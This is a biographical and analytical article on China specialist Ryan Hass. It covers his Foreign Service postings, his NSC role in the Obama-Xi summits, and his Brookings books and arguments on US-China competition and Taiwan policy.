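# Ryan Hass: from Foreign Service officer to director of the Brookings China Center

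## From the State Department to Embassy Beijing, 2001 to 2013

Ryan Hass is an American specialist on China and Taiwan and a former diplomat. He directs the John L. Thornton China Center at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and holds its Chen-Fu and Cecilia Yen Koo Chair in Taiwan Studies. He held both posts as of September 2026, when he took part in the Brookings podcast episode *What's lost when reporters leave China?* Before Brookings, he spent about 15 years in the US Foreign Service, including 2013 to 2017 as China director on the National Security Council staff at the White House.

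Hass grew up in Bellingham, Washington, and earned a bachelor's degree in international studies from the University of Washington in 2001. He then attended the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS), a graduate school in Washington, DC. His Brookings profile lists his time there as 2001 to 2002, but neither the profile nor his CV (Brookings, 2025) lists a degree from the school.

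Hass described how he came to the field in a short Brookings interview, *Meet Ryan Hass, Rubenstein Fellow in the Foreign Policy program* (Dews, 2018). He said scholarship "wasn't really on my radar" when he was growing up. When he was trying to make sense of world events in college, he found think tank writing the clearest guide. After his studies he "had a chance to enter the State Department", and as a diplomat he met some of the people whose work he had most admired, including Jeff Bader and Richard Bush. Both were Brookings scholars who had worked on Asia in government, Bader on President Obama's National Security Council staff and Bush as chairman of the body that conducts US relations with Taiwan. The interviewer had asked what inspired him to become a scholar, so his answer explains his later move to Brookings better than his choice of diplomacy. He gave no reason for specializing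 in China.

### The work of a Foreign Service officer

A Foreign Service officer is a career diplomat who rotates between embassies abroad and State Department offices at home. The United States had separate diplomatic and consular services until Congress merged them in the Rogers Act of 1924, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Department of State Personnel* (2018). The titles given at appointment still refer to both services. A list in the Congressional Record (2010) shows the Senate confirming nominees for appointment as Foreign Service officer, "Consular Officer and Secretary in the Diplomatic Service".

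Hass first did consular work, then worked on military relations in Washington, and later did political work. Consular officers interview visa applicants and help Americans abroad who have lost a passport, fallen ill or been jailed. New officers usually do a consular tour early on, whatever their intended specialty. Political officers follow the host country's politics by meeting officials, academics, journalists and activists and reading what the government publishes. They send reports, known as cables, to Washington.

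Because officers rotate between postings, even a specialist spends much of a career somewhere else. David Rank served 27 years and retired in 2017 as the second-ranking diplomat in Beijing. He did three tours at the Beijing embassy, two in Taiwan and one in Shanghai, but also worked in Afghanistan, Greece and Mauritius and on the Korea desk in Washington, according to a Center for American Progress biography. Officers also spend much of the time between postings studying languages. One bound for a country with a difficult language may study full time for a year or two at the Foreign Service Institute, the State Department's own school.

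Hass's first twelve years followed this pattern. The dates below come from his 2025 CV, and the job titles and the Ulaanbaatar entry come from his Brookings profile.

| Years | Assignment | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2002 | Office of International Exchange Programs, State Department | No title given |
| 2002–2003 | Foreign Service Institute | Korean language training |
| 2003–2005 | US Embassy Seoul | Consular officer |
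| 2005 | US Embassy Ulaanbaatar | Consular officer |
| 2005–2007 | Office of Taiwan Coordination, State Department | Political-military officer |
| 2007–2009 | Foreign Service Institute | Mandarin language training |
| 2009–2012 | US Embassy Beijing | Political officer |
| 2012–2013 | Foreign Service Institute | Indonesian language training |

Counted in whole years, that is about four years in language classes, five at embassies and three in Washington offices.

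### Exchange programs, Seoul and Ulaanbaatar

The first line of the table is the hardest to interpret because the CV lists Hass in the State Department's exchange programs office in 2001 and 2002, while the profile puts him at SAIS in those same years. The profile also says he attended SAIS "prior to joining the State Department", and its list of his past positions starts with Seoul. Some online biographies date his entry into the Foreign Service to 2003.

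The profile gives Hass's tenure in the Foreign Service as 15 years, and he left government in 2017. That suggests he joined in 2002, the year he began Korean at the Foreign Service Institute, rather than in 2001 or 2003. He most likely worked in the exchange office as a student, without a diplomatic commission, and became a Foreign Service officer in 2002. This is an inference from round numbers, and Hass has not published the date of his commission. In any case, 2003 appears to be the year of his first posting abroad, not the year he joined.

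After a year of studying Korean, Hass worked in the consular section in Seoul until 2005. In 2004 he received a Meritorious Honor Award, one of the State Department's internal commendations. His CV lists the year of each commendation but not the reason for it.

Only some of his biographies mention his time in Mongolia. The Brookings profile lists him as a consular officer in Ulaanbaatar in 2005. The 2025 CV omits the posting, as do the earlier versions from Brookings (2017), Brookings (2019) and Brookings (2021). A biography from McLarty Associates (2023), a consultancy that he advises, includes it, but the text on his diplomatic career matches the Brookings profile almost word for word, so it doesn't independently confirm the posting. The two versions need not conflict, because the CV gives only years and shows him both leaving Seoul and starting in Washington in 2005. A posting of a few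 weeks or months could fit in between, and he might well have thought it too short for a one-page CV.

### The Taiwan office

In 2005 Hass moved to the Office of Taiwan Coordination, the equivalent of a country desk for Taiwan within the State Department's Bureau of East Asian and Pacific Affairs. The United States has no embassy in Taiwan because in 1979 it ended diplomatic relations with Taipei and established them with the People's Republic of China. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and does not accept that a government can have formal relations with both.

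Congress responded the same year with the Taiwan Relations Act, which provides for relations with "the people on Taiwan" through a private body, the American Institute in Taiwan. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Inspection of the American Institute in Taiwan/Washington* (2012) describes the institute as both a nonprofit corporation and a State Department contractor that must follow the department's direction. According to the report, the institute's office in Taiwan does most of what an embassy does, including political reporting, trade promotion and security assistance. The office also offers consular services that the American Institute in Taiwan's *U.S.-Taiwan Relations* likens to those at diplomatic posts. Taiwan has a counterpart in Washington, the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office. Neither side treats the other's representatives as diplomats, and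 the agreements they sign are not treaties.

Because the institute is unofficial, for many years American officials posted there had to resign from government for the length of the tour, with a right to be rehired afterwards. Congress changed this in 2002, three years before Hass joined the office, and serving diplomats and military officers could then go to Taipei without resigning. Senior Taiwanese leaders make no official visits to the United States, but they stop there on the way to other countries, and the institute's chairman usually meets them on arrival and escorts them.

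Hass's title was political-military officer, which puts him on the defense side of the relationship with Taiwan. The Taiwan Relations Act commits the United States to make available the arms Taiwan needs for "a sufficient self-defense capability". By the 2012 inspection, defense ties included billions of dollars a year in sales of arms and services, along with dozens of military exchanges and visits.

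The lack of formal relations complicated arms sales to Taiwan. Elsewhere, a security assistance office in the US embassy generally manages the sale with the Pentagon. For Taiwan, the institute's small Washington office passed papers between the Taiwanese representatives and the US government and signed the formal letters of agreement. Payments also went through the institute. The US agency that supplied equipment or training billed the institute, which forwarded the bill to the Taiwanese office. That office paid into a special account, and the institute then wrote a check to the agency.

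The inspectors thought the system worked poorly. The institute's office in Taipei often did not know of deadlines in arms cases because the Washington office had not sent the documents. The State Department official responsible for overseeing policy under the contract told them he had not known he had that duty. The inspectors recommended that the Office of Taiwan Coordination take day-to-day charge of the institute's economic and political-military directors in Washington. The political-military director had held the job since 1999, including all of Hass's time in the office.

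It is unclear how far these findings apply to 2005 to 2007, because the inspection took place five years after Hass left, though the inspectors said management oversight had been weak for "many years". They did not mention him, and no published account describes which arms sales or visits he handled. His CV lists a second Meritorious Honor Award in 2006 and a Superior Honor Award, a higher commendation, in 2007. The basic arrangement was still in place in December 2021, when the State Department Office of Inspector General again described the East Asia bureau as managing an unofficial relationship through the institute.

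### Beijing

Hass then studied Mandarin for two years and served in the political section of the US embassy in Beijing from 2009 to 2012. The introduction to *Unpacking the Present Crisis in US-China Relations*, a podcast from the University of Pennsylvania's Center for the Study of Contemporary China, puts his time at the embassy at five years. That figure may include his language training, which began in 2007. All four versions of his CV list a three-year posting, and their dates rule out a longer one.

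This was a busy time for American diplomats in China. In the summer of 2010, according to Glaser's *Tensions Rise and Fall, Once Again* (2010), the US and Chinese governments clashed over two stretches of sea. After an attack sank the South Korean warship Cheonan that March, Beijing objected to the deployment of a US aircraft carrier in nearby waters before Washington had decided to send it. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton then irritated Beijing by setting out American interests in the South China Sea at a regional meeting in Hanoi.

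Two crises in 2012 involved American missions in China. Wang Lijun, the police chief of Chongqing and a former subordinate of the politician Bo Xilai, tried to defect at the US consulate in Chengdu. Gary Locke, then the ambassador, later discussed the episode in the Sinica Podcast's *A conversation with Gary Locke*. That spring, the blind legal activist Chen Guangcheng escaped from house arrest and headed for the US embassy in Beijing. In a recording used in a Georgetown University program on Locke, Clinton recalled the late-night call about Chen, who had broken a foot in the escape and was already on his way.

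A political section would ordinarily follow events like these, but no published source connects Hass with the reporting on any of them or shows how the section divided its subjects among its officers. In the 2018 interview, he talked about the White House and did not mention the embassy.

### The reporting award

Hass's awards suggest that his superiors thought well of his work in Beijing. He received a Meritorious Honor Award in 2010, a Superior Honor Award in 2011 and, in 2012, the Director General's Award for Impact and Originality in Reporting. The director general is the State Department's head of personnel. The CV lists the 2012 award as "for Diplomatic Reporting", evidently a shorter name for the same prize, and the profile connects it with his service in Beijing.

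The State Department's *3 FAM 4830 Annual Awards* (2004), a chapter of its internal manual, sets out the rules for the award. Any employee who knew a candidate's work could nominate them. The nomination was limited to three typed pages and had to come with three representative examples of the candidate's reporting. If the candidate worked abroad, the ambassador or the senior officer at the post had to endorse it. A committee chosen by the director general picked the winner, who received $10,000, a certificate signed by the secretary of state, an engraved desk set and a place on a plaque in the department. These rules date from eight years before Hass won, and details may have changed by then.

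The Brookings profile describes Hass's award as a yearly prize for the diplomat whose reports did most to shape American foreign policy. Although the award's title includes the word "impact", the criteria in the manual concern the work itself: the quality of the reporting and analysis, timeliness, presentation, relevance, and a discriminating use of several sources. A committee could apply all of these without tracing any decision to a cable. The award is good evidence that colleagues and superiors rated Hass's reporting very highly, but weaker evidence that the reporting changed policy. No public source identifies the winning reports or their subject, so an outsider cannot check whether they influenced policy.

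### Indonesian

Hass left Beijing in 2012 and spent the next year learning Indonesian at the Foreign Service Institute. He had served at the embassy in Seoul after studying Korean and at the one in Beijing after studying Mandarin, which suggests that the department had Jakarta in mind for him next. But none of his published biographies lists a posting to Indonesia, and in 2013 he went to the White House to work on China.

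## China director at the National Security Council, 2013 to 2017

Hass was director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia on the White House's National Security Council (NSC) staff for most of Barack Obama's second term. According to his Brookings profile, he advised Obama and senior White House officials on all aspects of policy toward the three places and coordinated how departments and agencies carried it out.

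Much of the job was coordination, because few China issues belong to one department. The 2015 agreement on hacking, for instance, involved the attorney general, the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and the intelligence agencies. An NSC director typically brings the relevant officials together, drafts the president's briefing papers for meetings with foreign leaders, and checks afterwards that the departments carry out what the leaders agreed.

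Hass reported to the senior director for Asia, who reported to the national security adviser. Daniel Russel was senior director until July 2013, when he moved to the State Department, according to a biography on ChinaFile. Evan Medeiros succeeded him and stayed until June 2015. Medeiros had earlier held Hass's job, joining the NSC staff in 2009 as director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Evan S. Medeiros* page. Daniel Kritenbrink, previously the second-ranking diplomat in Beijing, then held the post from 2015 to 2017, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Daniel Kritenbrink* biography. Susan Rice was national security adviser for nearly all of Hass's time at the NSC, having succeeded Tom Donilon in the summer of 2013. Hass's CV gives only the year he started, so it is unclear whether he overlapped with Russel or Donilon.

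Obama and Xi Jinping met nine times as presidents, and Hass was in the delegation for four of those meetings, according to his Brookings profile. In *Principles for Managing U.S.-China Competition*, Hass (2018) wrote that presidential meetings are "how business gets done" between the two countries. He argued that a fixed date forces officials to finish agreements that would otherwise drift. He also wrote that Beijing cares a great deal about ceremony, which lets Washington "trade protocol for substance".

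### Beijing, November 2014

The main result of Obama's state visit to China was a pair of climate targets. The United States aimed to cut its net greenhouse gas emissions to 26 to 28 percent below the 2005 level by 2025. China said its carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030 and that it would get about 20 percent of its energy from non-fossil sources by then.

The American target was a cut from a known starting point, while China's allowed emissions to keep rising for about 15 years and put no figure on the peak. But China had never before agreed to a peak. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on the announcement, the United States would have to speed up its emissions cuts from 1.2 percent a year to between 2.3 and 2.8 percent a year after 2020, and China would need another 800 to 1,000 gigawatts of nuclear, wind, solar and other zero-emission capacity, more than the capacity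 of all its coal-fired plants at the time.

The deal was cautiously worded. Each government promised only "best efforts" to reach the more ambitious end of its target, and China said it "intends" to raise its share of non-fossil energy. Ward (2014), on a London School of Economics blog, thought the deal was a good sign for the following year's climate conference in Paris but too weak by itself to keep warming below the agreed limit.

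The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2014) lists other results of the visit. The two countries extended business and tourist visas from one year to ten and student visas from one year to five. Their militaries agreed to notify each other of major activities and to follow common rules when their ships and aircraft met. China also dropped its resistance to a wider agreement abolishing tariffs on information technology products. The Congressional Research Service noted that this resistance had helped to stall the talks a year before.

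### Washington, September 2015

Xi's state visit to the United States came at a worse moment, amid American complaints including hacking, island building in the South China Sea and the treatment of lawyers and dissidents. The White House was preparing possible sanctions while it planned the visit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Nine days before the summit, Obama called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop".

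The two governments settled the issue late. Knake, in *Quick Reactions to the U.S.-China Cybersecurity Agreement*, a post for the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote that the deal emerged from an all-night session at a Washington hotel. Its terms appear in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015):

- Neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".
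- Each would respond promptly when the other asked for help with malicious activity coming from its territory.
- Ministers would review those responses twice a year, starting by the end of 2015, with a hotline for disputes.
- A group of senior experts would discuss wider rules for how states behave online.

Whether a theft broke the central pledge depended on its motive. A government that stole a company's designs to help a competitor would break the pledge, but one that stole them for its own military could claim it had not. Hass raised this gap in his 2018 paper by asking whether breaking into a defense contractor's network counts as traditional espionage or as theft for commercial gain. The terms also included no penalty for a breach. Obama told reporters that the question now was "are words followed by actions?" (American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference With President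 Xi Jinping of China*, 2015), and he kept the threat of sanctions in reserve.

At the same news conference, Xi also said that "China does not intend to pursue militarization" of the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, where it was doing construction work and which it calls the Nansha Islands. That statement later caused trouble. The White House fact sheet on the visit contains no agreement on the subject, but it does cover new military arrangements on air-to-air encounters and crisis communications, which added to those of 2014.

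### What became of the cyber pledge

When Obama met Xi in Paris two months later, he stressed "full adherence" to the pledge, according to the White House's *Readout of the President's Meeting with President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). In September 2016 both presidents reaffirmed the commitments, and Obama said the United States would keep monitoring China's compliance.

Hass thinks the pledge worked for a time. In August 2018 he wrote that the talks on commercial hacking had "led to behavioral change on a narrow problem". In January 2019, *Assessing U.S.-China relations 2 years into the Trump presidency*, a Brookings commentary he co-wrote, said China appeared to have resumed the theft after stopping at the end of the Obama administration. The month before, Washington had publicly censured Chinese officials for cyber-espionage, with support from Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

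If that account is right, the pledge held for little more than three years at most. Hass had worked for the administration that negotiated it, so he had some reason to judge it kindly, but he also reported that it had apparently broken down. Some later Chinese hacking, such as the Volt Typhoon operation, falls outside the pledge's terms. US intelligence says Volt Typhoon has placed cyber weapons in American water, power and transport systems for use in a conflict over Taiwan. The operation featured in a 2026 Atlantic essay covered in Raw Story's *Trump sent a dangerous signal that 'imperils Americans'*.

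### Hangzhou and Lima, 2016

Obama and Xi met in Hangzhou in September 2016, just before the G20 summit of large economies, and both countries formally joined the Paris climate agreement there. The White House's *Joint Statement—United States-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016) traced that step to the 2014 announcement and called the two countries' leadership a major contributor to the Paris deal. This is the clearest case of a summit result from Hass's time at the NSC contributing to a larger agreement, though the claim comes from the two governments.

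The other agreements were more modest. The presidents committed to work out rules for encounters between their coast guards and to cooperate more closely against the chemicals used to make fentanyl, according to the White House's *Readout of the President's Meeting with President Xi Jinping of China* (2016). They also had a "candid exchange" about the South China Sea, a diplomatic term for disagreement. An international tribunal had ruled for the Philippines against China that July, and Obama pressed Xi to respect China's obligations under the law of the sea.

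The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2016) records promises by the United States and China not to devalue their currencies for competitive advantage and to address excess steel capacity. Both countries also promised not to adopt general policies that make foreign companies hand over technology as a condition of doing business. Two years later, Hass still counted forced technology transfer among America's legitimate complaints about China.

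The last meeting took place in Lima on November 19, 2016, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, eleven days after Donald Trump won the presidential election. It produced little new. The two leaders reviewed eight years of cooperation, and Obama urged China to help launch the forum on steel promised in Hangzhou, according to the American Presidency Project's *Readout of the President's Meeting with President Xi Jinping of China* (2016). Xi said they were meeting at "a hinge moment" and hoped for a smooth transition, according to the American Presidency Project's *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With President Xi Jinping of China* (2016).

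At a launch event for his book in 2021, Hass recalled going to Trump Tower in the days after the election to brief the incoming team on China. Trump's advisers had been refusing briefings, he said, but Obama and Rice insisted on this one and told the briefers to give the facts and not try to persuade anyone. About five minutes in, the person across the table raised a hand and said they had heard enough. This person said that the United States and China were in "an existential struggle" and that when the new administration won, there would be "statues built in our honor". The story appears in Business Insider's *Trump administration officials thought they'd be memorialized in statues* (2021). It is Hass's version, told more than four years later, and he did not name the official.

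### Hass's own part

The White House documents on these meetings do not mention Hass, which is normal for someone at his level. His attendance shows that he worked on the meetings but not which terms he proposed or negotiated.

Other people had strong claims to credit. Eurasia Group, the consultancy that hired Medeiros in 2015, called him instrumental in developing the concept for Obama's 2014 visit to China. The firm had reason to praise a new recruit, but Medeiros was also Hass's superior at the time of the visit. The White House said the climate targets came from months of talks between the two governments. Knake congratulated a White House and State Department team on the cyber agreement without naming anyone.

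The most specific claim about Hass's role comes from R. David Edelman, a technology policy specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who also served in government. In the Brookings podcast episode *From Geneva* (2026), Edelman said that Hass had "run functionally" Xi's last state visit to the United States, in 2015, then asked him what officials are supposed to do when two presidents announce talks on a subject. Hass said he had been about to ask Edelman the same thing, and answered the question without accepting or correcting the description of his role.

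Edelman was a friend speaking in passing, more than ten years after the event, so his remark is plausible but not strong evidence. "Functionally" suggests that Hass ran the preparations without being formally in charge, which fits a director's job. Medeiros had left in June 2015, three months before Xi arrived, so Kritenbrink was new to the senior post, while Hass had been working on China at the White House for about two years. Hass probably did much of the daily work of putting the visit together, but that would not make him responsible for the cyber agreement, which needed decisions from people well above him.

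In the interview with Dews, Hass said the job had shown him "how all of the pieces of the U.S.-China relationship fit together", and he did not claim any agreement as his own work. He also discussed the administration's aims and diplomatic strategy toward China in *Diplomatic bookkeeping with Ryan Hass* (2019), a ChinaEconTalk podcast interview.

### The dispute over Obama's China policy

Critics say that Obama accepted promises from Beijing and did too little when it broke them. Some said so while Hass was still in the job. At a U.S. Senate hearing just after the 2015 visit, the senator who opened the session recalled that, before the visit, he and three colleagues had written to Obama to ask for a strong message to Xi on the East and South China Seas, hacking and human rights. The Trump administration similarly considered the approach that both parties had followed for decades "overly timid",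 in the words of the commentary Hass co-wrote.

The South China Sea is the hardest case for Obama's defenders. Xi's 2015 remark stated an intention, and it was loose enough for Beijing to argue over what counted as militarization. But Obama had raised the subject with him directly, and China still went on to militarize its outposts. Hass acknowledged this in his 2019 commentary, describing China as "undaunted" in those efforts.

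He defends the policy mainly by pointing to its purpose and comparing it with what followed. He and his co-authors wrote that the older approach aimed to reduce the risk of conflict and to cooperate where interests overlapped, as on climate change and North Korea. By early 2019, Trump's tougher line had produced few tangible results. Commercial hacking had apparently resumed, the trade deficit had grown and the work in the South China Sea continued. In *Lessons from the Trump administration's policy experiment on China* (2020), he similarly found that the new policy had not achieved its goals. In *A voice of reason within the Beltway*, a podcast from The China Project, he said the core question was not whether Americans should feel righteous about China's behavior but "what should we be doing about it?"

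This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks toughness alone would have worked. It answers the original charge less well, because Trump's failure to stop the militarization does not show that Obama responded well when it might have been easier to stop. Hass seems willing to concede some points. In a conversation recorded in May 2019 for the Center for the Study of Contemporary China, he judged Obama's record favorably on the whole, but the host found him "open to reflection and even critique".

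### The Korea desk

Hass left the NSC staff in 2017 and returned to the State Department as a political officer in the Office of Korean Affairs. He already knew Korean and had spent two years in Seoul. The posting was short. His CV, published by Brookings, lists it only under 2017 and lists him as a Rubenstein Fellow at Brookings that same year. No published account describes what he worked on in the Korean affairs post. To explain why he gave up a diplomatic career after 15 years, he told Dews only that he "jumped at" the chance to join Brookings.

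## Brookings fellow and Taiwan chair: books and policy arguments

Hass joined Brookings in 2017 in the first class of David M. Rubenstein Fellows. He later held the Michael H. Armacost Chair in the Foreign Policy program, and in April 2020 he took the Koo Chair in Taiwan Studies. A think tank chair is a named research post, usually funded by a donor, whose holder writes, briefs officials and answers reporters' questions on the chair's subject.

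The Koo Chair suited Hass, who had worked on Taiwan at both the State Department and the White House. His predecessor was Richard Bush, one of the scholars he had admired while working as a diplomat. Hass's CV on the Brookings website lists him as chair from April 2020 and doesn't mention an interim period, but he was still interim chair in March 2021, according to Brookings' transcript of the launch of *Stronger* (2021). By December 2022 his byline no longer included "interim". He kept the Armacost Chair until 2023, the year he became director of the China Center.

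### Work outside Brookings

Hass has been a nonresident fellow at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center since 2018 and a trustee of the Asia Foundation, a nonprofit that works on development in Asia, since 2022. He also sat on the board of the East-West Center, a research institution in Hawaii, from 2024 until February 2026.

Since 2017 he has also been a senior adviser to McLarty Associates and the Scowcroft Group, two consultancies that former White House officials founded to advise businesses on foreign markets and political risk. A client with factories in China can gain or lose a great deal from tariffs, investment rules or a crisis over Taiwan, which are the subjects Hass writes about. Knowing about such ties helps readers judge whether an author has a financial reason to prefer one policy over another, and this matters more when the author, like Hass, argues against treating China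 as an enemy.

His Brookings profile lists both firms among his affiliations but does not name their clients. The author note on his 2022 Foreign Affairs essay about Taiwan mentions neither firm. Nothing in the public record suggests that consulting has shaped his conclusions, which are close to the policy he worked on in government before he advised either firm.

### The argument of *Stronger*

By 2019, Hass was already making the argument of his first book. In the podcast interview where he asked what to do about China's behavior, he called the moment the most precarious in US-China relations since 1979, "or perhaps 1972". He told The China Project that he was "reluctant to accept the fatalism" of those in Washington who believed the two systems could not coexist. He also conceded that he could no longer confidently say Beijing was unreasonable to think the United States was trying to contain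 it.

Two years later, in *Stronger*, Hass (2021) offered an alternative he called competitive interdependence. He argued that the United States and China would remain rivals, but that each would still be helped or hurt by how well they coordinated on problems neither could solve alone, such as pandemics, recessions, climate change and the spread of nuclear weapons.

He explained the idea more fully to Putz in *Ryan Hass on His New Book "Stronger"*, an interview for the Carter Center. He said the rivalry would last because the two countries have different political and economic systems, both see themselves as leaders, and their interests clash on matters such as Taiwan and human rights. But they also trade about $700 billion in goods and services a year, American firms sell over $400 billion more inside China, and the two countries' researchers depend on each other. Hass concluded that neither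 country could impose its will on the other without suffering unacceptable harm, and that this interdependence "should bound competition".

That "should" can be a forecast or a recommendation, and the argument works only if it is at least partly a forecast. If governments can cut their ties when they choose, interdependence won't restrain them for long. Hass described something similar in October 2025, when he told Nikkei Asia that the "mega-trend" of the relationship was that both countries were trying to reduce their dependence and insulate themselves from each other. By then China had also used its control of rare earth elements and magnets as a weapon in the trade war, which shows that dependence can be a means of attack as well as a reason for caution. The economic part of the case looks weaker than it did in 2021, but this doesn't refute the book, since both countries still have to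 live with the same pandemics and the same climate.

### Why run faster

Hass argues in the book that the United States gains more by improving its own performance than by obstructing China. The China Project's *Ryan Hass on his new book, 'Stronger'* summed this up as running faster instead of trying to trip the other runner.

The advice depends on a judgment about who is ahead. In *China Is Not Ten Feet Tall*, a Foreign Affairs article published six days before the book, Hass (2021) warned against what Defense Secretary James Schlesinger had called "ten-foot-tall syndrome" during the Cold War, the habit of seeing Soviet rivals as giants. Hass saw the same habit in American thinking about China and thought it did practical harm, because anxious officials overreact and make decisions that leave the United States less competitive. At the launch he added that senior Americans who tour the world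 warning about China mostly show their own insecurity, and that allies who hear them may start to hedge.

The article sets China's weaknesses beside its strengths. China had eight workers for every retiree in 2021 and would have two by 2050. Its debt had risen from 141 percent of GDP in 2008 to over 300 percent in 2019, leaving less money for the move into more advanced industries that South Korea and Taiwan had made. It imported about half its oil from the Middle East, and its navy could not protect the supply in a war. Power was increasingly concentrated in Xi Jinping, which made it harder for officials to report bad news. The American economy was still $7 trillion larger than China's, and the United States had secure food and energy supplies, peaceful borders and the world's reserve currency.

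Hass did not predict a Chinese collapse, and told Putz that he would never discount "the sheer determination of 1.4 billion people". Some American analysts, by contrast, later declared that China's rise was over, a view that *Organizing American Policy Around "Peak China" is a Bad Bet* rejects as a basis for policy.

He also thought obstruction had worked poorly. According to his article, President Trump's tariffs did little to change China's trade practices, and China's retaliation contributed to a $28 billion bailout for American farmers and an estimated 245,000 lost jobs. In his view, open hostility would do even more harm. It would raise defense spending at the expense of other priorities, fuel racism against Asian Americans, and commit Washington to countering every Chinese move everywhere, with few allies joining in.

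Hass's recommendations were largely domestic. He wanted the government to restore research spending to its historical level, strengthen the social safety net, improve education and access to health care, and rebuild support for an open economy. Abroad, he wanted Washington to organize responses to global problems with its allies. He favored talking directly and regularly with China, encouraging it to contribute more to solving shared problems, and warning it clearly that Washington would resist actions such as attempts to shut the United States out of Asia or undermine U.S. commitments to Taiwan and American allies. He did not favor accommodation, because he expected Beijing to respond by testing how far it could go.

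### Objections to the book

Hass's own center hosted the launch, which was friendly, but Kylie Atwood of CNN raised the hawks' objection. She asked him why the United States should work with China on disaster relief or artificial intelligence when it could work with Japan and South Korea instead.

Hass answered that he had seen persistent diplomacy with China produce results on Ebola, Iran and North Korea, and secure the return of an American underwater drone that China had seized. He also argued that trying to cooperate makes it easier for other countries to side with Washington, because they do not feel they are joining an anti-China bloc, and that if the effort fails, "the world will know where the obstruction is".

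This is a good answer on diplomacy, and the point about allies is stronger because it holds even if Beijing refuses to cooperate. The answer gives less support to the claim that obstruction is not worthwhile. Broad tariffs are only one form of obstruction. A hawk could accept everything Hass wrote about them and still want to deny China particular technologies with military uses, a policy that would have to be judged on its own results.

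Another objection is that Hass assumed the United States would look after its advantages. He named domestic dynamism, alliances and international prestige as sources of American strength that China could not take away, but an American government can damage all three by itself. Brookings' *Does the United States need a China rethink*, a roundtable to which Hass contributed, includes a warning that if Washington has begun to abandon multilateral institutions and allied partnerships, it is left with its own economic and military power, which tends to be coercive. Hass had seen some of the danger, telling Putz that extreme partisanship was America's greatest weakness. At the launch he called the book "a bet" that the country would recover, as it had from five earlier periods of fear about decline.

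### Postponing the Taiwan question

The rivalry could most easily become a war over Taiwan, where Hass has advised playing for time. In 2023 he published *U.S.-Taiwan Relations: Will China's Challenge Lead to a Crisis?* with Bush and Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist now at the German Marshall Fund. Glaser returned to the title's question in an October 2026 interview, the Hoover Institution's *Taiwan*. She described a Chinese strategy of moving toward unification without firing a shot, through military pressure, psychological warfare, efforts to divide Taiwan politically, and legal and diplomatic moves against its sovereignty. She thought the losses an invasion would bring and Xi's purges of the military made China less likely to use force.

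A few months before the book appeared, Hass had proposed a policy based on similar ideas with Jude Blanchette, who was then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank. In *The Taiwan Long Game*, Blanchette and Hass (2022) called Taiwan "a strategic problem with a defense component" and argued that it had no military solution. They proposed judging American policy only by whether it helps keep the peace, not by whether it settles Taiwan's status or keeps the island permanently on America's side.

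They found no conclusive evidence that Xi had a fixed timetable for an attack, although he had reportedly told the military to be ready for a conflict by 2027 and had tied unification to a national goal set for 2049. They argued that an invasion could wreck Taiwan's economy, cut China off from foreign finance and markets, and bring in the United States and perhaps Japan, and that Xi would take that risk only if he thought he had no other option. In their view, Washington therefore had to make sure he never reached that conclusion, and to persuade leaders in both Beijing and Taipei that time was on their side.

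Deterrence on this view needs both a credible threat and a credible assurance, an idea the authors took from the game theorist Thomas Schelling. To make the threat credible, they wanted small, dispersed weapons in the region and more long-range antiship missiles, and they wanted Taiwan to stockpile food, fuel, medicine and munitions. For the assurance to be credible, Beijing must believe that the United States will not back Taiwan's independence if China refrains from force. Without that assurance, China has little reason to hold back, because it may expect to lose Taiwan anyway.

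The authors summed up the method as "do more and say less". They noted that the crises of 1995–96 and 2022 arose from highly visible political events, such as House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taipei, rather than from arms sales or trade. They advised Washington to give Taiwan practical help quietly and refuse symbolic requests, such as renaming Taiwan's office in Washington. They also warned that displays of force can backfire. President Clinton sent an aircraft carrier toward Taiwan in the 1995–96 crisis, and China responded with years of military investment that eroded the American advantage.

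Tanner Greer took issue with this in *We Can Only Kick Taiwan Down the Road For So Long* (The Scholar's Stage, 2022). He found the case cogent and agreed about empty symbolism. But he thought it assumed that Washington controls the pace of events and that a crisis can be put off forever, and he doubted the second assumption.

Greer had found a real weakness. Blanchette and Hass themselves wrote that no American forces deployable within five years would fundamentally change the military balance, and that China's position had improved for decades. Delay is risky if the other side is arming faster. Their policy therefore relies heavily on Xi continuing to see the economic and political consequences of war as too severe. It also requires Beijing and Taipei to be equally confident about the future, although they want opposite things from it. Hass does not appear to have answered Greer directly,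 but he and Blanchette defended the essay in a podcast, The China Project's *The best solution in Taiwan is no solution* (2022), where they discussed, among other things, why looking beyond the military side of the problem is not capitulation.

### The position in 2026

In March, Hass and Blanchette (2026) gave a better answer in *Adapting US Taiwan policy for a new strategic reality*, which summed up workshops that Brookings had run with the RAND Corporation, where Blanchette now worked. They still wanted to buy time, but "with clarity about what that time is for". They argued that Taiwan should use it to acquire drones, sea mines, antiship missiles and air defenses instead of large, conspicuous weapons, and that the United States should strengthen its alliances and send its most advanced forces to the Pacific. They also wanted American diplomats to get to know the next generation of leaders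 in Beijing and Taipei, who might find a settlement that the present ones cannot.

Hass and Blanchette also wanted more resistance to China's legal campaign, in which Beijing tells other governments that the 1971 United Nations resolution that gave it China's seat also settled Taiwan's status. They wrote that the resolution's text does not support this claim, and they found more agreement among the workshop's experts on countering it than on military deterrence.

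Postponement still has no guaranteed ending in this paper, but it has a clearer purpose than in the 2022 essay. The paper also acknowledges a large gap in its workshops, which treated the danger of nuclear war mainly as a background assumption even though China's growing arsenal already affects how credible an American threat is.

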